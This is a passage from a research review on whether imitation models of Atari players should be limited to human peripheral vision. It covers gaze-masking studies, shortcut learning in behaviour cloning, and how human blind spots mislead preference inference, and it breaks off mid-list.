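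### From the network to the player

The ablation (removing inputs to see how much worse a model does) measures what a network can extract from the periphery, which may include information no player used. In Space Invaders, the cannon keeps moving while the player holds down a key, so two consecutive frames reveal its direction. A network can then do well by predicting that the player will keep holding the same key. If the player is looking up at the aliens, the mask hides the cannon, and accuracy falls because the network loses this cue, even though the player didn't need to see the cannon to know which key was down.

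Krauss and Yairi left past actions out of the input so that the networks could not simply continue them, but they acknowledge that the images may still reveal some of those actions. They would need to test for shortcuts to find out how much of the drop comes from such cues.

Memory accounts for another part of the drop. A player looks at about six or seven places in 2.25 seconds, but the network with past frames receives frames from only four moments, including the present one. If the player looked at an enemy between two of those moments, the player may remember it, but the network never received that view. The ablation then counts the enemy as peripheral information, even if the player saw it only by looking straight at it.

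The ablation also errs in the opposite direction, because peripheral vision helps people decide where to look next. If a player notices an enemy moving at the edge of the screen and looks towards it, the circle moves with the recorded gaze. The network then receives the enemy in full detail without having to find it, whereas CR-Eyes has to find things for itself. Information that the player found through peripheral vision is therefore counted as coming from central vision.

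Even without these errors, the drop would not measure human peripheral vision, because none of the six networks had anything like it. The masked networks received less information from outside the circle than a person would, and the full-screen networks received more. The published drops don't show whether a network with realistic peripheral vision would perform closer to the full-screen networks or the masked ones.

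The recordings also limit the result. The slow, pausable games in Atari-HEAD gave players time to look directly at things, so people playing at normal speed may depend more on peripheral vision. Each game also has too few players to show how much people differ. In Demon Attack, the stronger of two players was slightly harder to predict than the weaker, except when the periphery was hidden. Krauss and Yairi say this could mean that the stronger player relied more on the centre, or just that the two networks had different amounts of data.

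### What attention maps add

In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi had already trained a network to find the smallest parts of the screen from which another network could predict the player's action, rather than hiding a fixed region. They did this for six of the Atari-HEAD games.

The first network divides the screen into a 21 by 21 grid and marks the cells to keep. The researchers fill the other cells with material from a randomly chosen frame, so prediction suffers if the network drops a useful cell and doesn't improve if it keeps a useless one. A setting caps the average share of cells that the network can keep. The result is a map of what helps to predict the player, and training requires no gaze data.

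In Freeway and Seaquest, keeping 2% of the screen's cells preserved at least 97% of the best accuracy, and no game needed more than 8%. Krauss and Yairi then compared the learned maps with gaze maps that covered about three seconds of looking and gave more weight to recent positions. When both kinds of map kept 16% of the screen, accuracy was on average 3.9 percentage points higher with the learned maps. These often covered where players looked, along with nearby objects that affected the decision. In Enduro, for example, the learned map included the player's own car, while the gaze map concentrated on the road ahead.

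Covert attention is one interpretation in the study of the parts outside the gaze map. The other is that the network used features the players never attended to, and the study has "no measurement" to separate the two. The player's car in Enduro could fit either interpretation, since its position on the road also reveals how the player has been steering.

A map that keeps 2% of the screen can still carry information from the other 98%, because the network that draws the map reads the whole screen first. An object can influence which cells the network keeps even if the object's own cell is dropped. The researchers also divided individual frames at random between training and testing, which probably makes the accuracies somewhat too high.

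They also used the maps to limit the view of agents that learned to play from the score. An agent limited to the learned maps improved on random play by about 10% more than an agent that saw the whole screen, but the difference was small enough to be chance. An agent limited to the gaze maps achieved 52% of the full-screen agent's improvement. So the places where people had recently looked left out much of what an agent needed to play well. But these agents had no peripheral vision, which a person looking at the same places would have had.

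### Hiding the periphery from people

Researchers can test the role of peripheral vision more directly by hiding part of an image. A window shows only the area around the gaze, while a central mask hides that area and leaves the rest visible. In *The contributions of central versus peripheral vision to scene gist recognition*, Larson and Loschky (2009) used both with 100 students. They flashed photographs for 106 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to move their eyes, and asked whether each one matched a word such as "beach" or "street". Guessing would be right half the time. The last column below applies Krauss and Yairi's normalisation to the results, with guessing in place of the most common action.

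| Visible part of the photograph | Share of its area | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 95.3% | none |
| Within 1° of the gaze | 0.4% | 57.0% | 85% |
| Within 5° | 10.6% | 86.0% | 21% |
| Beyond 5° | 89.3% | 94.7% | 1% |
| Within 10.8° | 50% | 92.2% | 7% |
| Beyond 10.8° | 50% | 88.7% | 15% |

Hiding everything within five degrees of where people were looking made almost no difference, but when they could see only that region, their advantage over guessing fell by a fifth. Peripheral vision was more useful overall because it covered a much larger area. When the visible areas were equal, people did better with central vision.

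The comparison also shows why the condition missing from the Atari study matters. The two regions contained much of the same information, so the loss from hiding one does not show how well people could do with the other.

Recognising a beach is very different from dodging cars, however. In longer tasks, people move their eyes, so the mask has to move with them. Nuthmann (2010), in *The contributions of foveal versus extrafoveal vision to visual search*, used circles 1.6, 2.9 and 4.1 degrees in radius while people looked for objects in pictures of real scenes. According to Krauss and Yairi, Nuthmann's 2014 article on such searches found that people did nearly as well without foveal vision but much worse with little vision outside the fovea.

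*The importance of peripheral vision when searching 3D real-world scenes* (David, Beitner and Võ, 2021) describes a virtual reality experiment that used a circle of the same six-degree radius as the Atari study. In a pilot with six people, windows with radii of four and six degrees both changed eye movements substantially. Central masks had a marked effect only at eight degrees.

Moving scenes can reverse this pattern. Clayden, Fisher and Nuthmann (2017), in *The relative importance of foveal vision in visual search*, had people look for stationary objects in a simulated scene that moved past them as if they were travelling through it. Losing foveal vision made the search significantly worse. The researchers suggest the objects blended into the general movement, so people had to look almost directly at them. Scrolling games such as Enduro and Riverraid might pose the same difficulty, so it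 is risky to assume from studies of still pictures that Atari players could manage without foveal vision.

The most relevant experiments restrict people's vision while they play. In *Measuring Spatial Distribution of Visual Attention in Action Video Game*, Yokoi, Watanabe and colleagues (2006) placed a window around the player's gaze and varied its size. Scores rose as the window grew, then changed little once it was more than 20 or 30 degrees across, according to *Effects of Peripheral Visual Information on Performance of Video Game* (Seya, Sato and colleagues, 2009).

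That is a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, well beyond the six-degree circle in the Atari study, so these players were using information that Krauss and Yairi's masked networks lacked. A circle of that size would cover between a quarter and just over half of the Atari-HEAD screen. If Atari players were similar, a model given the full screen would receive a large region that added little to the players' scores at any given moment.

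The evidence for such a boundary is weak. Yokoi's display was fairly small, so the largest windows may have left little of it hidden. Rare lapses can also fail to show up in scores, as happens in the Atari recordings. Seya and colleagues found a similar levelling-off in an arcade game played inside a dome, but with only three players, all professional game testers. Their window stayed at the centre of the display instead of following the gaze, so its size doesn't measure how far from the gaze players use peripheral vision.

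The boundary also depends on the game and the player. Seya and Watanabe (2013), in *Objective and Subjective Sizes of the Effective Visual Field during Game Playing*, found different sizes for a racing game, a falling-block puzzle and a word puzzle. When they asked players to set the window to the size at which they thought their play would change, the players were about right in the first two games but not in the word puzzle. Players' own estimates are therefore no substitute for measurement. Seya (2013), in *有効視野の特性とその測定手法*, a short review of how researchers measure the region, reports that it is wider than it is high and extends farther below the gaze than above.

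Better players seem to use more of their peripheral vision. Yokoi's stronger players benefited from larger windows than the weaker ones did, although the two groups' eye movements were about the same length. *Gaze Contingent Training Enhances Perceptual Skill Acquisition* describes experiments in which basketball players watched recorded games through windows and central masks and chose which teammate should receive the ball. Skilled players made better use of peripheral vision. The stronger player in Demon Attack hinted at the opposite, but this evidence comes from far more people. A limit fitted to one group of players could be too strict for a better group.

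### Giving players and models the same mask

The studies so far hide the periphery either from networks or from people, using different tasks and masks. Wang and Cottrell (2017), in *Central and peripheral vision for scene recognition*, came closest to combining the two by testing neural networks with the same kinds of masks, scene categories and yes-or-no questions that Larson and Loschky had used with people, though with different photographs.

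The networks showed the same pattern. They did better with the periphery than with the centre when the circle was five degrees in radius, and better with the centre when the areas were equal. The centre and periphery were equally useful at a radius of 7.4 degrees for people and 8.0 degrees for the networks. One network's results came closer to people's when the researchers stretched the centre of each image and compressed the edges, roughly as the brain's visual cortex does. In that task, the effect of removing information from a network was a reasonable guide to the effect on people.

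Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for a game. A researcher could do it as follows:

1. Recruit several dozen people and have them play several Atari games at a fixed speed, without pauses. If the game waited for them, they could scan the whole screen through the window before acting.
2. Have each person play with the whole screen, with windows of 3, 6, 10 and 15 degrees in radius, and with a central mask six degrees in radius. The masks must follow the gaze with very little delay, or players will glimpse what they hide.
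3. Train networks on the recordings made with the whole screen, and apply the same windows and central mask to the networks' input, centred on the recorded gaze.
4. Compare how much each mask lowers the players' scores and the networks' accuracy, using the lead over random play for people and over the commonest action for networks.

Players' scores and the networks' accuracy measure different things, so equal percentages would not prove much. The window sizes at which they level off are easier to compare, because both are in degrees. If players stopped improving at 10 degrees but the networks kept improving up to the whole screen, the extra accuracy would probably come from information the players weren't using. If both levelled off at about the same size, Krauss and Yairi's method would look like a sound guide to human vision. Players might also need a larger window than the networks, most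 likely because players use peripheral vision to decide where to look, while the networks are given the recorded gaze.

Practice would affect the result. People have little experience of seeing the world through a small moving window, while Krauss and Yairi's masked networks were trained only on such views. Wang and Cottrell tested masked images on networks trained on whole images and also trained new networks on masked images. Using both methods in the game experiment would show how much of a network's loss in performance came from unfamiliarity with masked images. Players would need to practice until their scores stopped rising before the main sessions began.

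The masked sessions would also include moments when the researcher knows for certain that the player could not see an object, which Atari-HEAD lacks. Suppose an enemy approaches outside a six-degree window, in a part of the screen the player has not looked at since the enemy appeared. A full-screen model trained on ordinary play will often predict that the player dodges. A model that receives only what was visible through the window has no basis for that prediction. If one model predicted the masked players' actions better, that would be stronger evidence that it remains faithful to human play when viewing conditions change.

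## Whether models learn shortcuts that people cannot use

A network that predicts players' actions from the whole screen may rely on things the players never acted on. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained a network to copy recordings of a skilled program playing Pong. The network struggled when they covered the scoreboard. A second network, trained with the scoreboard covered, coped whether or not it was visible. The score evidently helped to predict the recorded actions, although a player doesn't need it to return the ball.

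A shortcut is a cue that predicts the player's recorded actions even though the player did not act on it. Causal confusion occurs when an imitation model relies on a shortcut, which fails when the model itself acts. Limiting the model to what the player could perceive would remove only some shortcuts.

### Which shortcuts a perceptual limit would remove

| Type of cue | Example | Could the player have used it? | Would a realistic limit remove it? |
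|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | The score in Pong | Yes | Only if it happens to be too far from the gaze to read |
| Imperceptible | The exact brightness of a pixel, or the positions of many distant objects at once | No | Yes |
| Trace of the last action | The movement of the player's own ship between two frames | Yes | No |

Cues that people see but ignore are common outside games too. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl, and then fail when someone takes the bowl away. The person could see the bowl too, so limiting the robot to human eyesight would not prevent this.

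In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle can serve as a shortcut because it follows the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that learned from the score against an opponent that always tracked the ball, and often won with the full 21 points. Against a person, or an opponent that moved to track the ball only when the ball was approaching, they did no better than an agent choosing actions at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that such agents commonly rely on the opponent's paddle. These agents weren't imitating anyone, but an imitation model could pick up the same cue, which people can also see.

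Traces of the last action are even harder to remove, because players know which key they are holding down. A perceptual limit can even add a cue. Krauss and Yairi point out that a mask showing only a circle around the player's gaze also reveals where the player was looking. A model playing by itself would lose that cue or have to guess the gaze position.

### Why training favours copying the last action

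Suppose that a game has two actions, moving and staying still, which players use equally often. They repeat their last action in 90% of frames. At 20 frames a second, that means switching about twice a second. The thing they are responding to, such as an approaching ball, predicts their action in 85% of frames. If the two cues go wrong independently, the best-fitting models look like this:

| Model's input | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | Likeliest action when the model is at rest and the ball calls for moving |
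|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | 90% | 0.325 | Stay still |
| Ball | 85% | 0.423 | Move |
| Both | 90% | 0.221 | Stay still |

Copying the last action predicts the next one better than using the ball does, by either measure. But a model that only copies will never move if it starts at rest and always takes its most likely action. Adding the ball as an input lowers the loss, as the information inequality guarantees, but doesn't change the model's top choice in any frame. When the two cues disagree, the last action is right 61% of the time, so the model's top choice always follows the last action.

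Choosing actions at random in proportion to their probabilities would help. The model with both inputs would then move in 39% of the frames when it was at rest and needed to respond to the ball by moving, so it would start within three frames on average. The model that receives only the last action would also start moving eventually, but at moments unrelated to the ball.

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) found that a model controlling a simulated drone did almost nothing but copy the last command sent to the drone, which was part of its input. Lee trained the model on about 5.5 million frames of flights by an expert program. Its typical error on flights held out of training was only 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 of its test missions.

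To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the corresponding input from an unrelated frame. Swapping the last command typically changed the model's new command by 0.85 metres per second. Swapping the camera image or the destination changed it by 0.01, so the camera had almost no effect on how the drone flew.

Removing the last command from the input didn't solve the problem, because the model copied the drone's measured speed instead. A later version received neither input and had also trained on corrected flights. It stopped copying, but its typical error on the expert's flights rose to 0.31 metres per second. The same could easily happen in Atari, where consecutive frames can reveal which key the player was holding. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) tried to train networks to discard such information. This worked when the input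 was a short list of measurements but helped little when the input was images.

Some copying is realistic, since people do hold keys down. The trouble starts when the last action outweighs everything on the screen.

### Experiments that print the last action on the screen

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the problem with an imagined car that has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that receives images of the dashboard can predict braking from the light, but it will then brake only if it is already braking, so it would drive better with the dashboard covered.

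In one experiment, researchers printed the last action as a small white number in the lower left corner of each image from three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on images with and without the number. When a network played the game, the number showed the network's own last action, so a network that had learned to copy the number would keep repeating itself.

In all three games, the networks that received the number played worse, and they either needed many more recordings to catch up or never caught up. In Pong, adding the number reduced the loss on held-out recordings but also lowered the score. De Haan and colleagues reprint a similar result from a driving simulator, where adding the car's recent path improved predictions of the driver's actions but raised average collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

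To fix this, they compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers and trained one network that could work with any subset of them. They then let the network play with different subsets and kept the one that scored best. In Pong, this preserved the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. But the method selects whatever helps to win, which isn't necessarily what the demonstrator used.

Park and colleagues designed a method, OREO, that doesn't require playing the game during training. It first sorts small regions of the image into as many as 512 visual types, so that the paddles tend to fall into one type and the score into another. During training, it randomly switches off each type half of the time, which stops the network from depending on any single object. They tested it on 27 games, with and without the printed number, using recordings of play by a program called DQN. In the scores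 below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference score.

| | Mean, no number | Mean, with number | Median, no number | Median, with number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 82.0% | 73.2% | 46.7% | 44.1% |
| OREO | 114.9% | 105.6% | 53.6% | 51.2% |

The number harmed performance less than de Haan and colleagues' results would suggest. It lowered the score of plain behaviour cloning in 18 games but raised it in eight, including Enduro and UpNDown, possibly because Park and colleagues gave their networks a single frame, so the last action also supplied useful information about motion.

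OREO raised the mean by about 33 points without the number and 32 points with it, so most of its benefit did not depend on the planted shortcut. Park and colleagues think it also prevents shortcuts that occur naturally. In Enduro, the plain network concentrated on the player's car and the scoreboard, while the OREO network also responded to approaching cars and scored more than twice as much. Some of the gain may just come from reducing overfitting. OREO spreads the network's attention over everything on the screen, which is close to the opposite of imposing a perceptual limit.

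### Using gaze to rule out irrelevant cues

Both of those studies used programs as demonstrators. *GABRIL* used people, and tried to steer the network away from the printed number by training it to respond where the players had looked. Its loss for each frame is essentially

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-g_i)^2$$

where $L_{\text{action}}$ is the usual penalty for mispredicting the player's action, $M$ is the number of pixels, $f_i$ is the network's activity at pixel $i$ and $g_i$ is the value of the gaze map there. The weight $\lambda$ was 10 for the Atari games. The gaze map combines the current gaze position with earlier and later ones, which are fainter the further away they are in time.

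The method assumes that gaze ignores irrelevant cues. If $s$ stands for everything that matters to the decision and $t$ for everything else, the assumption is

$$P(g \mid \mathrm{do}(s,t)) = P(g \mid \mathrm{do}(s,t'))$$

where "do" means that a researcher sets the values deliberately. Changing the printed number, for instance, should make no difference to where people look. *GABRIL* concedes that this can fail, because irrelevant things may distract even an expert.

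The assumption probably held in this experiment. *GABRIL* describes adding the number to the training images and mentions only one set of Atari recordings, so the players most likely never had the number on their screens. A real scoreboard would be a harder test because players do glance at it.

The abstract reports an improvement "around 179% more" than that of other methods. This percentage compares gains over behaviour cloning, so it doesn't mean that scores rose by 179%. The figures below are the gains from the results tables, averaged over 15 games, with medians in brackets.

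| Method | Uses gaze | Gain over cloning, no number | Gain over cloning, with number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGL | Yes | 1.4% (0.1%) | 0.8% (−1.3%) |
| OREO | No | 13.0% (9.9%) | 11.3% (7.0%) |
| *GABRIL* | Yes | 13.0% (8.8%) | 27.1% (21.5%) |
| *GABRIL* with OREO | Yes | 21.9% (16.1%) | 29.3% (25.4%) |

On the ordinary game images, using gaze raised scores no more than OREO did without it. With the number on the screen, *GABRIL* raised scores by more than twice as much as OREO, which is good evidence that gaze helped the network ignore the number. CGL, the earlier method that raised scores in nearly every game in its original tests, barely helped in either condition.

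The gains with the number start from a lower base, because the number reduced the score of plain behaviour cloning in all 15 games, by a median of 26%. In 11 of the games, *GABRIL* with the number still scored lower than plain behaviour cloning without it. When a researcher knows what the shortcut is and can delete it, deleting it works better than using gaze.

The number was also more consistently harmful here than in Park and colleagues' recordings of a program. In UpNDown, it lowered plain cloning's score by 25% with human demonstrators but raised it by 12% with DQN as the demonstrator. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) notes that several oddities of behaviour cloning, including a strong dependence on the choice of inputs even when data is plentiful, have appeared mostly in recordings of people, and suggests that human play may differ in structure from a program's. The two Atari studies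 also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but results from recorded programs may understate how prone models of people are to shortcuts.

Gaze data does little to stop models from using subtler traces of the last action. For example, the movement of the player's own ship reveals the last action, but players have good reason to look at the ship, so a gaze map would often mark this shortcut as important. *GABRIL* says that its method was not designed to address the copying of earlier actions.

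### Cues that people cannot perceive

These experiments test what happens when a model uses something that a person would ignore. They don't directly test human perceptual limits, because people can see the printed number. A readable digit needs at least five rows of pixels, which would make it 1.7 degrees high on the Atari-HEAD screen. Kalpadakis-Smith and colleagues found that people could read a lone disc less than one degree wide at 15 degrees from their gaze. A realistic limit on acuity would therefore leave the number legible from much of the screen, unless other objects crowded it.

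Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of whether models that imitate game play use imperceptible cues. Such a test would hide the last action in a tiny change of brightness or in the arrangement of a distant cluster of enemies. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes changes to images that people can't see but that alter patterns networks rely on to identify objects. So networks can use information that people can't perceive, at least when classifying photographs.

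It is less clear how often the usual Atari input contains such information. The images are too coarse to hold much fine detail, so the information would most likely involve many objects at once. For example, a network trained on Freeway could compare the positions of cars in every lane at the same instant. If the cars follow a repeating pattern, the network could use their positions to infer how long the game has been running and what the player usually did at that point. A player could not take in the whole pattern at a glance. This shortcut is plausible, but no experiment has yet shown a network using it.

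### Would more data remove the shortcuts?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the idea that these failures come from misidentifying causes. They argue that the data in de Haan and colleagues' experiments included everything that influenced the demonstrator's action, so behaviour cloning would learn the right response given unlimited recordings covering every situation and a flexible enough network. They blame the failures on limited data or an unsuitable network, and say feedback makes them worse.

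The feedback is the kind of drift that can ruin a model's play in Montezuma's Revenge, where one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, which lead to more mistakes. If a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ in each frame of familiar play, and a game lasts $T$ frames, the number of mistakes can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1% and a game of 1,000 frames, $T\epsilon$ is one mistake and $T^2\epsilon$ is 1,000, or one in every frame. Copying actions makes the drift worse because the model is more likely to repeat an action after taking it, even if it was wrong.

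Spencer and colleagues also report that behaviour cloning did reasonably well when they repeated some of the earlier experiments with better training and different networks. On a simulated hopping robot, for instance, it scored 3,258, compared with the demonstrator's 3,554. But their results table covers only simple control tasks with programs as demonstrators, and includes no Atari games. They consider these tasks too easy to reproduce the problems engineers meet in practice.

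The two explanations overlap considerably. In the example with the ball, the model learns a real regularity in the recordings, which stops holding because the model's own last action replaces the player's. The explanations differ mainly in the remedy. Someone who blames shortcuts will want to remove inputs. Spencer and colleagues would keep the inputs, use a simulator to find where the model drifts, and give more weight to recordings of similar situations. That works only if the recorded players sometimes reached those situations.

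They accept that behaviour cloning can fail even with unlimited data when something hidden from the model influenced both the situation and the demonstrator's action. Tagor and colleagues tested such cases with simulated robots, and the success rate of every method that used all its available inputs fell to almost zero when conditions changed. Recordings of people usually have such a hidden cause, because they don't include what the player noticed or intended. In Freeway, a player's failure to notice a car can explain both where the chicken is and the player's next step forward, but a model given only a few frames has little evidence of that failure.

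Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, proved that in one special case no amount of data removes the shortcut. A robot already has a trained model, which proposes an action $a_b$. When it goes wrong, a human operator takes over and performs $a_h$ instead. A small second network then learns the correction

$$\Delta^*=a_h-a_b$$

so that adding the correction to the original proposal gives the operator's action. It might seem helpful to tell the second network what the first one proposed. But then, for any correction network $\Delta$, there is an ordinary imitation network

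$$f(a_b,x)=a_b+\Delta(a_b,x)$$

that makes exactly the same errors on every example, where $x$ stands for the camera images and the robot's position. The reverse is also true, so the two learning problems have the same best solutions however many examples there are. If the robot proposes moving 3 cm and the operator moves 5 cm, the second network can subtract the 3 for free, but it still has to work out the 5 from the images. It gets no benefit from the skill of the original model.

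To solve this, Guo and colleagues withheld $a_b$ from the second network. With two hours of human corrections, their method raised a real robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

This is one of the few cases in which the person cannot use the shortcut. During a takeover the robot never carries out its own proposal, so the operator cannot see it, and withholding the proposal from the network brings the network's information closer to the operator's. But the proof does not extend to Atari, because it depends on the input being part of the quantity to be predicted. The proof also does not rule out that data could help in another way. With enough takeovers, the second network could learn the operator's whole action well, and the shortcut would do no harm.

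### Why held-out recordings miss shortcuts

Researchers usually test a model on held-out recordings. This detects memorisation, but a shortcut that works in the training recordings usually works in the held-out ones too. The printed number, for example, would show the player's last action in both sets if it did so in either. Keeping neighbouring frames together, as Krauss and Yairi did, helps keep near-copies of training frames out of the test set, but it doesn't remove shortcuts like this one.

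The worse model can even score higher on held-out data. In the example with the ball, the copier scores 90% and the other model 85%. Park and colleagues measured a network's accuracy on held-out games of Pong as it trained and found that accuracy didn't track how well the network scored in the game, so stopping training when accuracy peaked would not have produced the best player.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) explains that a better test has to break the pairings a model saw in training. Suppose a robot in training always finds a red mat on the table when told to pick up a cup, and a blue mat when told to pick up a plate. Testing it with the same pairings can't show whether it follows the instruction or the mat. The tester has to put the blue mat on the table and ask for the cup.

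Ordinary recordings include some frames where the player switches actions, so the last action differs from the current one. A model that only repeats the last action gets all of these frames wrong, while a model that tracks the ball still gets 85% of them right. Reporting accuracy on these frames separately would be a simple way to flag this shortcut. It would not work for a cue that always matches the player's action in the recordings.

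Letting the model play exposes shortcuts that depend on the player's behaviour, such as the printed number, but not shortcuts that keep working as long as the game stays the same. The Pong agents, for example, seemed to play very well until their opponent changed.

### A test for reliance on unseen cues

De Haan and colleagues observe that switching the brake light on and off while watching the driver would soon establish that the light doesn't cause braking. The same reasoning gives an invariance test for perceptual limits, which changes only things the player could not have perceived and checks whether the model's action changes:

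1. Choose some changes that people should miss, such as turning one enemy around in a distant cluster or slightly altering the brightness of an object far from the gaze. With an eye tracker, the researcher can make the change while the player's eyes are moving.
2. Check that people really do miss them. Show volunteers the original and changed versions under the same conditions, and keep only the changes that they detect no more often than chance.
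3. Apply the changes to game situations that the model has not trained on. Editing the game's memory is better than painting over the image, because it produces situations that could actually occur. If the model receives several frames, change all of them consistently.
4. Give the model both versions and count how often its top choice differs. Record the change in its probabilities as well, since a tiny shift can reverse a near-tie.
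5. Have people play on from the same saved moments, sometimes in the original version and sometimes in the changed one, and compare their next actions.

Testing people also requires pairs of identical versions, because people don't always act the same way twice. Suppose players choose different actions in 22% of identical pairs and in 23% of pairs where one version has an unseen change. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, that one-point difference is well within the margin of error. If the model's top choice differs in 15% of the changed pairs and in none of the identical ones, the model is responding to a change that had no detectable effect on the players' choices.

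The researcher should also make visible changes, similar in size, to objects the player is looking at. A model that fires in every frame would pass the invariance test perfectly but fail this one.

A model that fails the test may still imitate people well. It may use a distant object that the player couldn't see to work out something the player remembered, much as a driving model can use side cameras in place of hearing. To tell a harmless substitute from a shortcut, the researcher would have to break the link between the object and the information the player acted on, then compare the model with people again. If the model still responded to the object while people played as before, limiting its input would be a reasonable next step.

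## What perceptual limits change when preferences are inferred from behaviour

Suppose a player overlooks a car, steps in front of it and is hit. A model that does the same is imitating the player correctly, but an algorithm that tries to learn what the player wants makes a mistake if it treats the collision as a choice.

### How a blind spot becomes a preference

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their actions instead of copying those actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the usual reasons for doing this: the machine may have to outperform people, work in new surroundings or be interpretable.

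The algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to actions. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, is that people take better actions more often:

$$P(a\mid s,R)\propto e^{Q_R(s,a)}$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, if $R$ is the reward they are pursuing. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each candidate reward:

$$P(R\mid \text{recording})\propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R)$$

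In both formulas, $s$ is the true state of the game, so the algorithm assumes that the player knew all of it.

Take the earlier Freeway players, who notice 90% of the dangerous cars near the chicken and 30% of the distant ones, and wait whenever they notice one. With only two actions, the difference in value between stepping forward and waiting equals the logarithm of the odds that players step forward. The algorithm therefore infers these values:

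| Dangerous car | Players step forward | Inferred value of stepping forward, relative to waiting | Machine that pursues the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the chicken | 10% of the time | −2.2 | Never steps forward |
| Far from the chicken | 70% of the time | +0.85 | Always steps forward |

A good imitation model would step in front of 70% of the distant cars, as the players do. The machine with the inferred reward always takes the best action under that reward, so it makes the players' mistake every time and steps in front of all the distant cars, even though it receives the whole screen.

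This happens because the algorithm can value collisions differently in different places. If it had to use one value for all of them, and near and distant cars were equally common, the best fit would be −0.41. The machine would then wait for every car, but it would give collisions less than a fifth of the weight inferred from near cars alone, so it could enter traffic to reach a modest prize on the far side of the road.

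### When the algorithm is wrong about what a person knew

Steinhardt and Evans describe the general form of this error in a 2017 post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, want its side effects or have picked up the wrong pill, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences.

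Forgetting causes the same difficulty. In another of their examples, a person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. An algorithm given only the key presses may infer that the person likes resetting passwords. Similarly, a game player who forgets an enemy once it leaves sharp vision could appear to be seeking it out.

Steinhardt and Evans also warn against misjudging what a person can do. If an algorithm wrongly treats an action as available to someone, it may infer that they strongly preferred not to take it. Reaction time matters here because the player in the recorded Freeway collision probably had too little time to dodge even a car in plain view.

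A perceptual limit that is too strict can also distort the inferred preferences, because the person knows more than the algorithm assumes. Suppose an algorithm assumes the player sees nothing outside a six-degree circle around their gaze. If the player swerves to avoid a car seen from the corner of the eye, the swerve will seem to have no reason, and the algorithm may infer that the player prefers the side of the screen they swerved towards.

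Predicting actions accurately does little to prevent wrong inferences about preferences, because the recordings never contain the preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. An algorithm that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. Collisions in Freeway are similarly rare, so misreading them would barely affect its accuracy.

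They also show that a wrong model can become very confident. In a simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last day. After she has waited six days, an algorithm that allows only for random errors is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she writes it, the algorithm attributes the whole sequence to random errors, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. An algorithm that also allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

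Steinhardt and Evans consider recordings made on a computer more promising for inverse reinforcement learning than videos or books, because a researcher can store both what the screen displayed and what the person did. In a fast game, however, what the person perceived can be very different from what was on the screen.

### The Freeway collision as evidence

Suppose that a Freeway player fails to dodge a car, and that an algorithm has to decide whether this player minds collisions. Before the game, it considers both answers equally likely. A player who minds collisions fails to dodge 5% of the cars they see. A player who doesn't mind fails to dodge half of them, and neither player has any reason to dodge a car they haven't seen, so both fail half the time. If $u$ is the chance that the player did not see the car, then

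$$P(\text{does not mind}\mid\text{failed to dodge})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5u+0.05(1-u)}$$

If the algorithm assumes the player sees everything, $u$ is 0 and the answer is 91%. If it assumes an 80% chance that the player missed the car, the answer is 55%, and the algorithm learns very little from the collision.

More recordings make the mistake worse. Suppose that a player who does mind collisions meets 100 dangerous cars and doesn't see 80 of them. On average, the player fails to dodge 41: half of the 80 unseen cars and one of the 20 seen ones. An algorithm that assumes the player sees every car puts the probability that the player doesn't mind collisions at almost 100%. One that accounts for the 80% of cars the player doesn't see reaches the right answer, but gives it a probability of only 84%, because the recordings don't show which of the 41 failures were oversights.

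### Inferring what a driver attended to

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tackles the related problem of inferring from people's actions what they attend to. It builds on value-guided construal, the theory that people plan with a simplified picture of a situation, called a construal, that contains only some of the objects in it. A driver about to overtake needs to consider the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but can leave out a car parked beside the road.

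The method works in these steps:

1. For each possible construal $C$, work out how a driver would behave if only the objects in $C$ existed. Call this policy $\pi_C$.
2. Score the construal by how well that policy would do in the real situation, minus one point for each object in it:

$$\text{VOR}(s,C)=V(s,\pi_C)-|C|$$

3. Add a bias $H_\lambda(s,C)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)$. For ice, $\phi$ counts the visible ice patches in the construal, and $\lambda$ is the driver's tendency to attend to ice (if positive) or ignore it (if negative).
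4. Let the driver choose a construal at random, favouring those with higher totals:

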